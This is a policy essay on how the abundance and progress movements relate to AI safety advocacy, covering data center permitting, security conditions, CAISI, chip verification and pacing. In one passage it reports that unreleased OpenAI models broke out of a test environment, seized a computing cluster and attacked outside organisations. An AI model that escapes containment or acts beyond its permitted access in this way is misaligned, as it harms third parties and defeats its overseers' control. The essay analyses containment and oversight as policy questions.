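# Abundance, Progress and Safety: Rival Ways to Argue for AI Policy

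## What the abundance, progress and AI safety movements each want

The abundance and progress movements overlap and are strongest in the United States. Their members believe that rich countries build and invent too little, and that governments cause much of the shortage. AI safety advocates try to persuade governments and companies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. The two camps share some people and funders, but they disagree about whether combining the case for AI safety with a case for building more makes the safety case stronger or weaker.

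The movements disagree about whether the government should speed up the building of large AI data centers, and on what conditions. Such a center holds tens of thousands of specialized chips that run day and night. In *Compute in America* (2024), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a single center uses tens of megawatts of power, about as much as a city of 100,000 people, and expected far bigger ones. "Compute" usually means the chips and data centers that train and run AI. Developers keep needing more of it for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. By the institute's figures, the computation used for these models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

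A government can help a data center project by issuing permits faster, shortening environmental reviews or moving it up the queue for a grid connection. It can do this without conditions, or it can ask in return for clean power, access for outside testers, or compute security, which means protecting the center and the models inside it against theft, spying and sabotage. It can also refuse to help. Someone from the abundance movement may see the same permitting problems that hold up apartments and solar farms. Someone from the safety movement may see a place where a company could train a dangerous model, or a spy could steal one. The neighbours often worry about something else, such as their electricity bills.

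### From progress studies to "Abundance"

Progress studies came first. In July 2019 Patrick Collison, of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in The Atlantic. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They argued that no broad movement existed to understand or speed up those advances, and they proposed a discipline to do it. Part of their case is compound growth. If discoveries raise living standards by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents; at 3 percent, they end up about two and a half times as well off. Collison and Cowen wanted the field to be closer to medicine than to biology, with the aim of speeding up progress as well as understanding it. Their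 examples concern how to choose scientists, fund research and manage firms, and the article does not mention AI.

The phrase "abundance agenda" comes from a January 2022 Atlantic essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems*. While waiting in the cold outside a library for a rapid COVID test, Thompson had wondered why a rich country still had too few of them nearly two years into a pandemic. He blamed policy, specifically slow approvals and late orders. He argued that America also has too few doctors, partly because its residency system restricts their number, and too few homes, because local rules forbid taller buildings. New York opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later it took about 17 years to add three. In *A Path Forward for Liberals*, Thompson told Publishers Weekly that he had been thinking mainly of medical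 supplies, housing and energy, and that he widened the idea to science and technology while reporting the book that followed.

That book, which Thompson wrote with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, made the idea a cause in Democratic politics. *Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025) argues that a better future requires building and inventing more of what people need, and that America's shortages are largely "chosen scarcities". It says that for decades Democrats helped people pay for things like health insurance, rent and college but gave little attention to their supply. If supply cannot grow, the book argues, a subsidy pushes up the price or forces rationing. The median home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020.

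Klein and Thompson argue that supply can't grow because of bottlenecks, the rules and reviews that can stall a project. In one of their examples, cited in City Journal's review, approving housing construction in San Francisco takes 523 days and getting building permits takes another 605. Many of these rules began as responses to real harms. American builders polluted the air and water after the Second World War, and the environmental laws that stopped them now delay clean energy too. Other bottlenecks come from attaching too many well-meant requirements to a single project, a habit known as "everything bagel liberalism". The Washington Examiner's *Abundance versus "everything bagel" liberalism* gives the example of the Biden administration's semiconductor subsidies, for which applicants had to supply an environmental questionnaire, an "equity strategy" and plans to include disadvantaged groups.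 Anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to a data center permit can expect the same complaint, because a security standard can look like one more of these requirements.

The other half of the diagnosis is weak government. Klein and Thompson describe "a right that fought the government and a left that hobbled it", and the result is low state capacity, meaning that government lacks the staff, skills, money or authority to carry out its decisions. They want to fix this without shrinking the state. As Bernard Prusak notes in Commonweal, they fault Elon Musk for slashing what government does instead of reimagining what it can do, and they want public money to spur new technologies, for instance through promises to buy a product once somebody invents it. The abundance they want is "not indiscriminate", so in principle a supporter can favour building homes quickly and some kinds of AI slowly.

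The book's introduction probably comes closest to the AI safety debate when it discusses nuclear power. Between 1973 and 2024 the United States started and finished only three new reactors, and Klein and Thompson blame the federal government for failing to weigh risk properly. An opponent of AI regulation can take that as a warning that frightened regulators hold back useful technology. But the fault Klein and Thompson identify is bad judgement about risk, which could also lead a government to approve something dangerous.

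AI itself appears in the scene that opens the book. It is 2050. The reader wakes under solar panels, drinks desalinated seawater and eats vegetables from a skyscraper farm, while drones deliver medicines from factories in orbit. Most people now finish a week's work in a few days, thanks to AI, and they lose no pay by it: AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so society shares its profits. The New Republic, in *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, treats this AI wealth as the mechanism that makes the whole future possible. That seems too strong. Klein and Thompson credit a combination of AI, labour rights and economic reform for the shorter week, and most of the scene runs on cheap electricity. It is fair to say, though, that the AI in this picture arrives without trouble. Nobody has had to test it, guard it or decide against building it. (Thompson has since written about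 the technology's downsides.)

The AI industry also uses the word "abundance", but in a different sense, which causes some confusion. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, quotes a promise of "radical abundance" from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis means the plenty that would follow if machines could do almost any work. The abundance agenda is a programme for permits, public agencies and construction, and people can support it even if they doubt every forecast about AI.

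### Three organisations, several views of AI

The Institute for Progress opened in January 2022. Its founding statement, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), gives its mission as accelerating scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The founders chose science funding, skilled immigration and protection against pandemics as their first subjects, using a test borrowed from effective altruism. Many AI safety advocates come from that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The founders were therefore concerned with catastrophe from the start, though they had pandemics in mind.

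The institute supports building data centers quickly, with conditions. When it began working on the issue in 2024, it set three goals: build data centers in the United States, power them with next-generation energy, and speed up development of the security technology that protects the models. It later proposed Special Compute Zones, regions where data centers would get faster permits in return for strong security. In *Preparing for Launch*, from August 2025, it argued that too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence over attack.

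The Roots of Progress Institute works on culture more than legislation. It trains writers who explain progress to a general audience and runs an annual conference in Berkeley. Partners for the October 2026 meeting included the Institute for Progress and the Abundance Institute. The institute's founder, Jason Crawford, set out his view of AI in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk. He backs thorough testing of models before release, monitoring afterwards, and plans that companies draw up in advance for more dangerous systems. He opposes any new agency that must approve models before release, and any licensing of chips or training runs.

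Crawford thinks effective altruists see progress as nearly unstoppable, so that resisting it might delay it by a decade or two at most, whereas people in his movement see it as fragile and easily lost. If he is right about fragility, an approval agency could do far more harm than delaying particular models. Collier replies that society can also steer progress by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Crawford agrees that this is possible but asks how anyone can tell in advance which technologies are which. Without an answer, he suspects, calls to steer progress turn into general calls to slow it down.

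The Abundance Institute favors the lightest regulation of the three. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, told a House subcommittee in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025) that the institute works to create the cultural and policy environment in which emerging technologies can thrive. Chilson and Smith (2025), writing in a personal capacity, asked the White House for rules that are "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" in their *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. They argued that a general-purpose model poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody applies it to a purpose, so the law should focus on uses and mostly leave developers alone. They also wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and a one-year deadline for connecting new power plants and large electricity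 users to the grid.

Chilson and Smith also attach a condition to fast permits. The Institute for Progress would use the permits to get more security, while Chilson and Smith suggested that federal agencies give priority to projects in states with AI-friendly rules, which would encourage states to regulate less. An advocate who hears that "abundance people" support building data centers faster has learned very little until she asks what they want in exchange.

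Some in the abundance movement would rather avoid AI. The New Republic reports that Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the Abundance 2025 conference, recalled being asked about the abundance position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." But Inclusive Abundance, which organises much of the movement, lists AI among its five core policy areas.

### What safety advocates ask for

Safety proposals range from publishing information to stopping development. The mildest require disclosure, as California's SB 53 does by making the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI counts that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the existing parts of an American system, which suggests how widely disclosure is now accepted.

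Testing requires more of government. Frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI, to test models before release. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a stronger "CAISI+" with a clear mandate over large-scale risks and its own platforms for finding dangerous capabilities. This is effectively a state capacity proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has gone further and called for independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories, according to the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

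Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without stopping it. Clark reported in his newsletter that in July 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help them pace AI development. They were concerned about automated AI R&D, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI, because it could make AI advance faster than anyone can check it.

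The Institute for Progress responded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It accepted that evidence supports rapid movement towards automation, but thought it much less clear how large the resulting speed-up and danger would be. It still recommended some preparation, because the risks could be serious and because disruption might provoke a backlash and badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centers. It called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many measures, and warned against deciding lightly to slow AI. The institute, a pro-building think tank, is therefore closer to many safety advocates than to Chilson and Smith on whether to prepare, but it still differs from the employees on whether to slow down.

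At the strict end of the AI safety movement, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and prepare for international agreements. They compare several possible futures and judge that all except an "Off Switch and Halt" carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They seem unlikely to welcome faster data center construction before such a switch exists. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* that it wants America to "stay ahead in the race", which gives it good reason to want secure data centers on American soil. Both groups fear severe harm from AI, but they disagree about whether American leadership reduces or increases the danger.

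### Compatible policies and a persuasive message

People who argue about abundance and AI safety often confuse two questions. The first, compatibility, is whether a government can pursue both programmes or whether each undoes the other. The second, persuasion, is whether a pro-building frame wins people over to AI safety or puts them off. A frame is the way an advocate presents an issue, which determines what seems to be at stake and who seems to be on which side.

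Whether the movements' proposals are compatible is a separate question from whether combining their arguments persuades people. Suppose Congress offered fast permits to data centers that met a strict security standard. A permitting reformer and a safety researcher might both approve, while a voter who dislikes the data center down the road hears only that safety campaigners want more of them. Or an audience might like a speech about plenty even though the bill it promotes removes testing requirements. To judge compatibility, one has to read the proposals and see who gets the permit, what they must do in return and who can say no. Evidence about persuasion comes from polls, experiments and the record of actual coalitions, including how people react to technology donors funding abundance groups.

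The audience for the message also matters. In its founding statement, the Institute for Progress argued that Congress gets the most done on subjects that attract little attention, when sponsors avoid stirring up partisan feeling. If that holds for AI, a security standard for data centers needs the agreement of some officials and legislators, and the public's reaction to the word "abundance" hardly matters. This was a reasonable bet in 2022, but by early 2026, The New Republic reported, localities in Maryland, Missouri, Georgia and Indiana had paused new data center construction, and candidates in Virginia were winning elections by running against it.

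## The case for a shared agenda: capable government and secure data centers

Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute argues that safety is part of progress, because safer lives are better lives and people mostly reduce danger the way they do everything else, by inventing and building. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP) took the same view of AI in a 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. If they are right, people who want to build more have no reason to treat AI safety as a burden, since it is one of the things to build.

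This argument draws largely on a history of people fixing problems after they caused harm. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. That works when the world can absorb the first accident, but some harms leave no chance to correct them. A model's weights are the numbers that a company pays a fortune to compute, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If a spy copies them, the company cannot get them back. An engineered virus would keep spreading while doctors worked out what it was. Crawford's argument probably still holds in a narrower form, in which protection against harms like these has to exist before the danger does.

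Computer security offers more reason for hope than biology. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws, and Project Glasswing let defenders use it to patch their code before attackers had anything similar. IFP estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy an equally capable model by the end of the year, which left defenders about four months. In biology, IFP argues, attackers are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. IFP therefore wants the government to stockpile respirators, keep factories ready to make treatments, and spend $80 million a year on a system that tests travellers and wastewater for new pathogens.

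This resembles the shortage of COVID tests that prompted Derek Thompson's essay on abundance. A government that can't supply tests in one pandemic is poorly prepared to protect people from a worse one. Someone who cares only about state capacity and someone who cares only about AI-designed viruses could both ask for the same respirator factory.

### Faster permits in return for security

IFP's most direct attempt to combine safety and building in one policy is the Special Compute Zone. The last part of *Compute in America*, from early 2025, proposed regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on a single job, such as training a model, and it may span several data centers. Five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear plants, and about 50 times what the biggest AI clusters used at the time.

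The safety half of the proposal starts from a market failure. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running a stolen copy costs comparatively little. If a model is stolen, the company loses business, but the public bears the risk that a hostile government will misuse it, so the company has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for protection against China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. The companies might all be better off if every one of them paid, but none wants to be the first to pay.

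Government would offer to speed up data center projects, above all by getting them electricity sooner. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. In a zone, officials would open up federal land and old coal or nuclear sites, where much of the power infrastructure already exists. They would exempt low-impact steps, such as design work, from long environmental reviews. The Energy Department would release loans in stages, so that a company planning a new kind of reactor would not have to bear by itself hundreds of millions of dollars in early costs. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to put defense-related orders ahead of others, to move data center projects up the queue for turbines and transformers.

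In return, companies would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP listed existing federal standards as a baseline, including the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, but acknowledged that these don't fully protect an AI data center. Federal agencies would therefore help screen employees, track equipment shipments and stage attacks on the centers to find weak points. Such terms have a precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act. Chipmakers that wanted money under the act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the conditions.

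In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist describes the aim as making top-level security "a sensible commercial decision". In its 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, IFP also asked the Defense Department to run a pilot data center at Security Level 4, which means it could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. No AI training center had reached that level.

IFP designed these measures to prevent theft, but they might also help contain a model. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A hardened data center would be a safer place to test such models. It would not stop a company from knowingly releasing a dangerous model, so the zones would do little for an advocate who mainly fears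 that.

### Would companies pay?

The bargain works only if companies want faster permits badly enough to accept security requirements in exchange. They might, given the price of chips. IFP put the cost of a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, and the electricity for each chip at about $552 a year. On those figures, leaving a chip idle for a month wastes roughly $940, about what its electricity costs over 20 months. A company facing that loss cares far more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply, and it might accept a lot of inspections to save a year.

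Several things weaken the government's bargaining position, though. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind most of the reviews that IFP wants to shorten, covers projects that use federal land or money. A company that builds on private land, with its own money and gas turbines, may largely avoid it. IFP itself warned that Gulf states were also courting AI companies, with cheap power and huge state investment funds. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas has remarked that data centers are already being built without much trouble, and where local opposition does stop them, a faster federal review may not help.

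Earlier delivery of turbines is probably the best thing the government can offer companies in a deal. Easier rules can help every company at once, but turbines are scarce, and a company can't get ahead of other buyers just by choosing a different site.

The abundance agenda could also undercut the bargain, because its supporters want quick permits for everyone. On its *Emerging Technology* page in October 2026, IFP called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act the most comprehensive permitting bill yet. The better such a general reform works, the less a company gains from a special zone and the less security the government can ask for in return. A safety advocate who likes the bargain should therefore want the security conditions written into the general reform, or at least settled before it passes.

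The original proposal would also have gained some of its speed by sacrificing public consent. IFP suggested that officials could classify environmental documents, which would make it harder for opponents to sue, and could invoke a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. IFP may have underestimated how much people living nearby would resent this.

Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025, are similar to the special regions. They offer data centers faster planning approval and help with power. A mid-sized country would probably find it harder than the United States to require security measures in return for such help, because a company that dislikes the terms can build in another country.

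### What happened to the security conditions in 2025

The United States had a version of this bargain on paper for about six months. On January 14, 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The data centers were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

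The leases required tenants to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights, to report who was investing, and to limit the role of anyone the government distrusted on security grounds. Tenants also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) to work together on evaluating models they developed or ran at the site. The evaluations would cover national-security risks and "other significant risks". This took the order beyond IFP's zones, which were meant to stop other people from stealing a dangerous model, because it also gave the government a way to find out whether a model was dangerous.

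Biden's order also set many other conditions. Tenants had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, plan to offer spare computing to start-ups, and either buy a share of American-made chips or work towards using them. Applicants also had to describe their labour standards. *Abundance* calls this kind of policy an "everything bagel" because it loads too many goals onto one project. IFP objected to the clean-power rule, because it expected gas turbines to supply much of the power in the near term, and complained that the order lacked a full plan for speeding up permits. But it thought the security conditions were too weak.

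President Trump revoked the order on July 23 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Under the new order, a project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Help can include loans, grants, tax incentives and quicker environmental review. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, the government presumes that the aid alone does not trigger the National Environmental Policy Act.

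The order mentions national security only in general terms. For example, agencies must keep their financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military bases are subject to security considerations. It does not require companies to protect their model weights, cooperate in testing or disclose their investors. The government kept the benefits and extended them to many more projects, but stopped requiring security commitments in return.

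Agencies could still put security terms into individual leases. The Energy Department (DOE) chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. The law firm Perkins Coie lists requests for proposals at all four between September and October 2025. But a company that dislikes the terms at Oak Ridge can seek help under the same order for a project elsewhere, where no one is required to impose them.

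The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, did support work on guidelines for protecting model weights. By late August 2026 its 103 recommendations were in "varying states of progress", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That same month IFP was still calling for the guidelines, and it judged that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. So the market failure remains, and the government has already given away much of what it might have offered in exchange for better security. This seems the most serious evidence against the bargain so far, because it shows that a president can adopt the fast permits that a policy paper pairs with strong security and leave out the security.

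### The 23 recommendations of August 2026

IFP's later work relies less on the bargain and more on building up the government. It was prompted by the July 2026 letter on pacing from AI company employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. IFP replied in August with 23 measures in seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, the American lead over China, and diplomacy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote approvingly that the measures would give governments more options (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*), though he had already supported pacing.

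Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five criteria for choosing a measure:

- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D never becomes dangerous.
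- It should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The focus on irreversible harm fills the gap in Crawford's argument, because learning from accidents fails when the harm can't be undone. The requirement that a measure be worthwhile even if the danger is exaggerated probably helps most in building a coalition, because skeptics can still want better-protected software or a competent agency. Some safety advocates will disagree with the worry about misuse, since it counts against a powerful new licensing body.

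The competent agency would be CAISI. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. An earlier IFP proposal paired that sum with a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. These budgets are small for this industry. At IFP's figure of $45,000 per chip, $84 million would pay for a data center of fewer than 1,900 H100s. IFP says CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, to place its own staff inside the frontier companies, and to pay those companies for safety and security work, for instance by subsidizing the computing their safety teams use.

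The agency also needs information from AI companies. IFP points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. It asks Congress to legislate on incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and publication of how companies manage the risks of automated AI R&D. It would rely on companies to publish most scientific and commercial details voluntarily, which seems optimistic, since IFP itself complains that they now publish very little.

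Verification technology, which lets one party check how another is using its chips, may be where the goals of building and safety are most compatible. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI research. Each would gain by cheating, and today neither could check on the other without large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. IFP describes several less intrusive methods. Power meters could help distinguish training, which tends to produce large, synchronised peaks in a data center's power use, from everyday use of a finished model, which draws power more steadily. An inspector could re-run a small sample of the computations to check that they match what the owner declared. Chips could carry secure hardware that reports what they are doing without revealing trade secrets.

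None of this is ready. A company might disguise its training runs or tamper with the meters, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to fund prototypes, hardware for testing and eventually a data center that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. Some verification devices give attackers another way in, so IFP thinks the most verifiable data center and the most secure one should be separate facilities.

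### A conditional version of pacing

Verification matters so much to IFP because of how IFP defines pacing. In Fist and Khan's version, experts would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI R&D likely to pose severe risks. IFP's example of a threshold is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and researchers out of that work and into making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI.

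People who disagree about the future of AI could accept such a rule. Someone who expects no explosion in AI abilities should expect never to reach the threshold, so they lose little by agreeing. IFP adds that progress under this kind of pacing might still be much faster than it is today, because the limit would apply to one activity and the freed resources would go to others. IFP is less clear about who would make companies move those resources. It leaves open whether the US government should even try to influence where they go, and it does not ask companies to commit to the guidelines that CAISI would write.

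Fist and Khan say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", partly because a government might regulate badly. For now they recommend preparation, which postpones the dispute over whether to slow AI at all.

### Does faster building bring the danger closer?

A reader who commented on Fist and Khan's post liked most of it but asked how a plan to shift effort away from ever more capable models could include extending America's lead in AI, which would presumably mean more work on those models. This is the central objection to the shared agenda. IFP itself strengthens it by reporting that the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. Unless something changes, much of the capacity in a new data center will go to the work that worries the letter's signers.

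IFP answers that a lead gives the United States time. It estimates that the country has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that its models are about eight months ahead. If that margin were wider, American companies could shift chips from automated AI R&D to safety research without being overtaken, and American diplomats would have more to bargain with. IFP thinks tighter export controls could add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add about seven more, by an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

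This reply is better than it looks, because most of it has little to do with building faster. Of the seven measures IFP lists for extending the lead, five are meant to keep chips, chipmaking tools or models out of the wrong hands. Only two, on electricity supply and data center construction, would speed up building at home. But the reply works only if somebody spends the extra time on safety. A company with a two-year lead over China still has American rivals a few weeks behind, and they are the competitors IFP blamed in 2025 for weak security.

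The construction measure could have dealt with this but doesn't. IFP now proposes industrial zones that communities choose to join. Developers would get faster permits after signing enforceable agreements to provide benefits such as direct payments, school funding or guaranteed tax revenue, and they would have to supply or pay for their own power. That is a sensible answer to angry neighbours, and a clear improvement on classified environmental reviews. But security is now only one of the things federal agencies would check when choosing a site, and companies would not have to protect their models better to get a permit. If the permit also required the security that IFP asked for in 2025, and a promise to respect CAISI's thresholds, the claim that building gains time for safety would be much easier to believe.

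## The case that they conflict: speed and regulation

The Institute for Progress thinks the United States can build quickly and still prepare to limit the most dangerous research. Many people on both sides doubt this. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, believes that fear of technology has entered the abundance movement. Some safety advocates believe that abundance supporters are applying the dislike of delay they learned from housing to AI, and that this could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

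### The charge of "techno-panic"

Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributed the fear to temperament. He wrote that some people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption that come with market capitalism and new technology, so their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "were inevitable". The piece appeared on September 21, less than three weeks after Senator Sanders proposed such a ban, which Walker (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

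People's motives for supporting a ban don't settle whether it is wise, because they could all be timid by nature and still be right about the danger. A week earlier, Matthew Yglesias, who has spent years arguing for more housing, had asked skeptics to concentrate on their "object-level doubts" about the risk. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) also complained that opponents of regulation spend too much effort painting the people who worried first as weirdos. He agreed that the early worriers are eccentric, much as the founders of unlikely companies are, but thought they had shown a lot of foresight.

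In *Superintelligence soon* (July 2026), Pethokoukis attacked AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group wants the United States and China to agree to a temporary joint pause in frontier research. Pethokoukis found the scenario's economics weak even if its claims about the technology are accepted, and suggested that one plainly absurd premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario. That rule seems too strict, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about growth and still be right that people might lose control of AI.

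Kokotajlo also does not seem averse to disruption. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth and abundance. In their introduction to a podcast interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox note that his slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

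In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an extreme proposal that would in effect outlaw promising progress. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies will end life on Earth if they succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. Chilson's criticism fits his earlier advice to focus regulation on how AI is used. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an Abundance Institute paper, accepts that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics reason calmly, but objects to "fear appeals and threat inflation".

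The July 2026 break-out at OpenAI is awkward for Chilson's approach because OpenAI had not released the models, so there was no customer's use to regulate. Chilson could reply that attacking another company's computers is already illegal. But liability after the event works less well if the victims don't survive to sue.

### Habits learned from housing

People who work on housing learn to distrust delay. If a city approves a badly designed apartment block, the neighbours have to look at it, but the next block can be better, and in the worst case the bad one can be pulled down. Each month of review makes the people who would live there wait longer for a home. A reformer who always leans towards approval will make some mistakes, but they will be small and local compared with the homes gained. The same approach works fairly well for solar farms and transmission lines.

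Waiting for evidence of harm before adding a rule makes sense for housing, where mistakes can be corrected, but with superintelligence the evidence might be an irreversible catastrophe. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, wants governments to prohibit it now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

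But delay can do permanent damage too, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure, and this is the pro-speed side's best reply. A pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep funding it, and that a pause would scare them off and probably cause a long AI winter. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The financial part of the argument is plausible for a total halt but weaker for pacing, which would let companies keep earning money from their existing models.

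### The dispute between progress studies and effective altruism

The two movements were already arguing about this in June 2021, when Jason Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on a forum for effective altruists. Crawford (2021) pictured humanity in a car. Both movements like the trip and would prefer to go faster if the car doesn't crash. Effective altruists think the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing down, and worry that some of the other passengers want to turn round.

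One respondent changed the travel analogy. Travellers on holiday have limited time and should hurry, but for people emigrating for good, a short delay hardly matters compared with arriving at all.

Most of the replies were milder than Crawford had expected. Several people said that speeding up technology was probably good but not the best use of an additional dollar, since countries already spend about 2 percent of their income on research and almost nobody works on preventing extinction. One respondent thought funding AI safety research was much more effective than "a diffuse and ineffective effort to slow the technology". Crawford could accept a short moratorium in a particular field while scientists worked out safety problems, as geneticists had done.

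By the time of their 2024 dialogue, Collier and Crawford disagreed mostly about how much anyone can know about AI risk. Crawford said people in his movement tend to refuse to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, because too much is unknown. Collier agreed that such numbers can give a false sense of rigour, but didn't accept that the risk is unknowable, because most of the arguments start from existing technology and look only a few years or decades ahead. Crawford could point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who once thought humanity might have to build advanced AI sooner to defend against self-replicating nanotechnology. Few people in AI safety would now give that advice.

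Crawford also pointed to the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers spent decades testing electrical parts and building materials and greatly reduced the number of fires. It is a good model of safety as practical work, but those engineers could learn from frequent fires. Collier's historical example counted against the safety side. Americans had good reasons to fear nuclear weapons, but the country ended up overregulating nuclear power. Collier could "easily see us making that kind of misstep", because people who raise an alarm can't control how strongly others respond.

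Since then Crawford has become more impressed by AI but, judging by his published views, no keener to restrain it. In March 2026, after six weeks of programming with an AI agent, he wrote on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*, that it was "now impossible not to see" that AI would change the world. A digest he published in February included items headed "Now is the time to improve security and institutions" and "AI regulation that kills creativity".

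In *More Was Possible*, Collier criticised the most pessimistic wing of AI safety, finding Yudkowsky and Soares's book less coherent than their earlier writing. Replying to a critic under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded some careless wording but maintained that the book's story requires a radical jump in ability from all earlier AI to the first human-level AI.

Safety advocates have shifted more. In 2021, most of Crawford's respondents either didn't want to slow AI or thought trying would be futile. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project now wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. So the two movements now agree more about how powerful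 AI will be, but disagree more about whether to slow it.

### What a year of delay costs: an illustration

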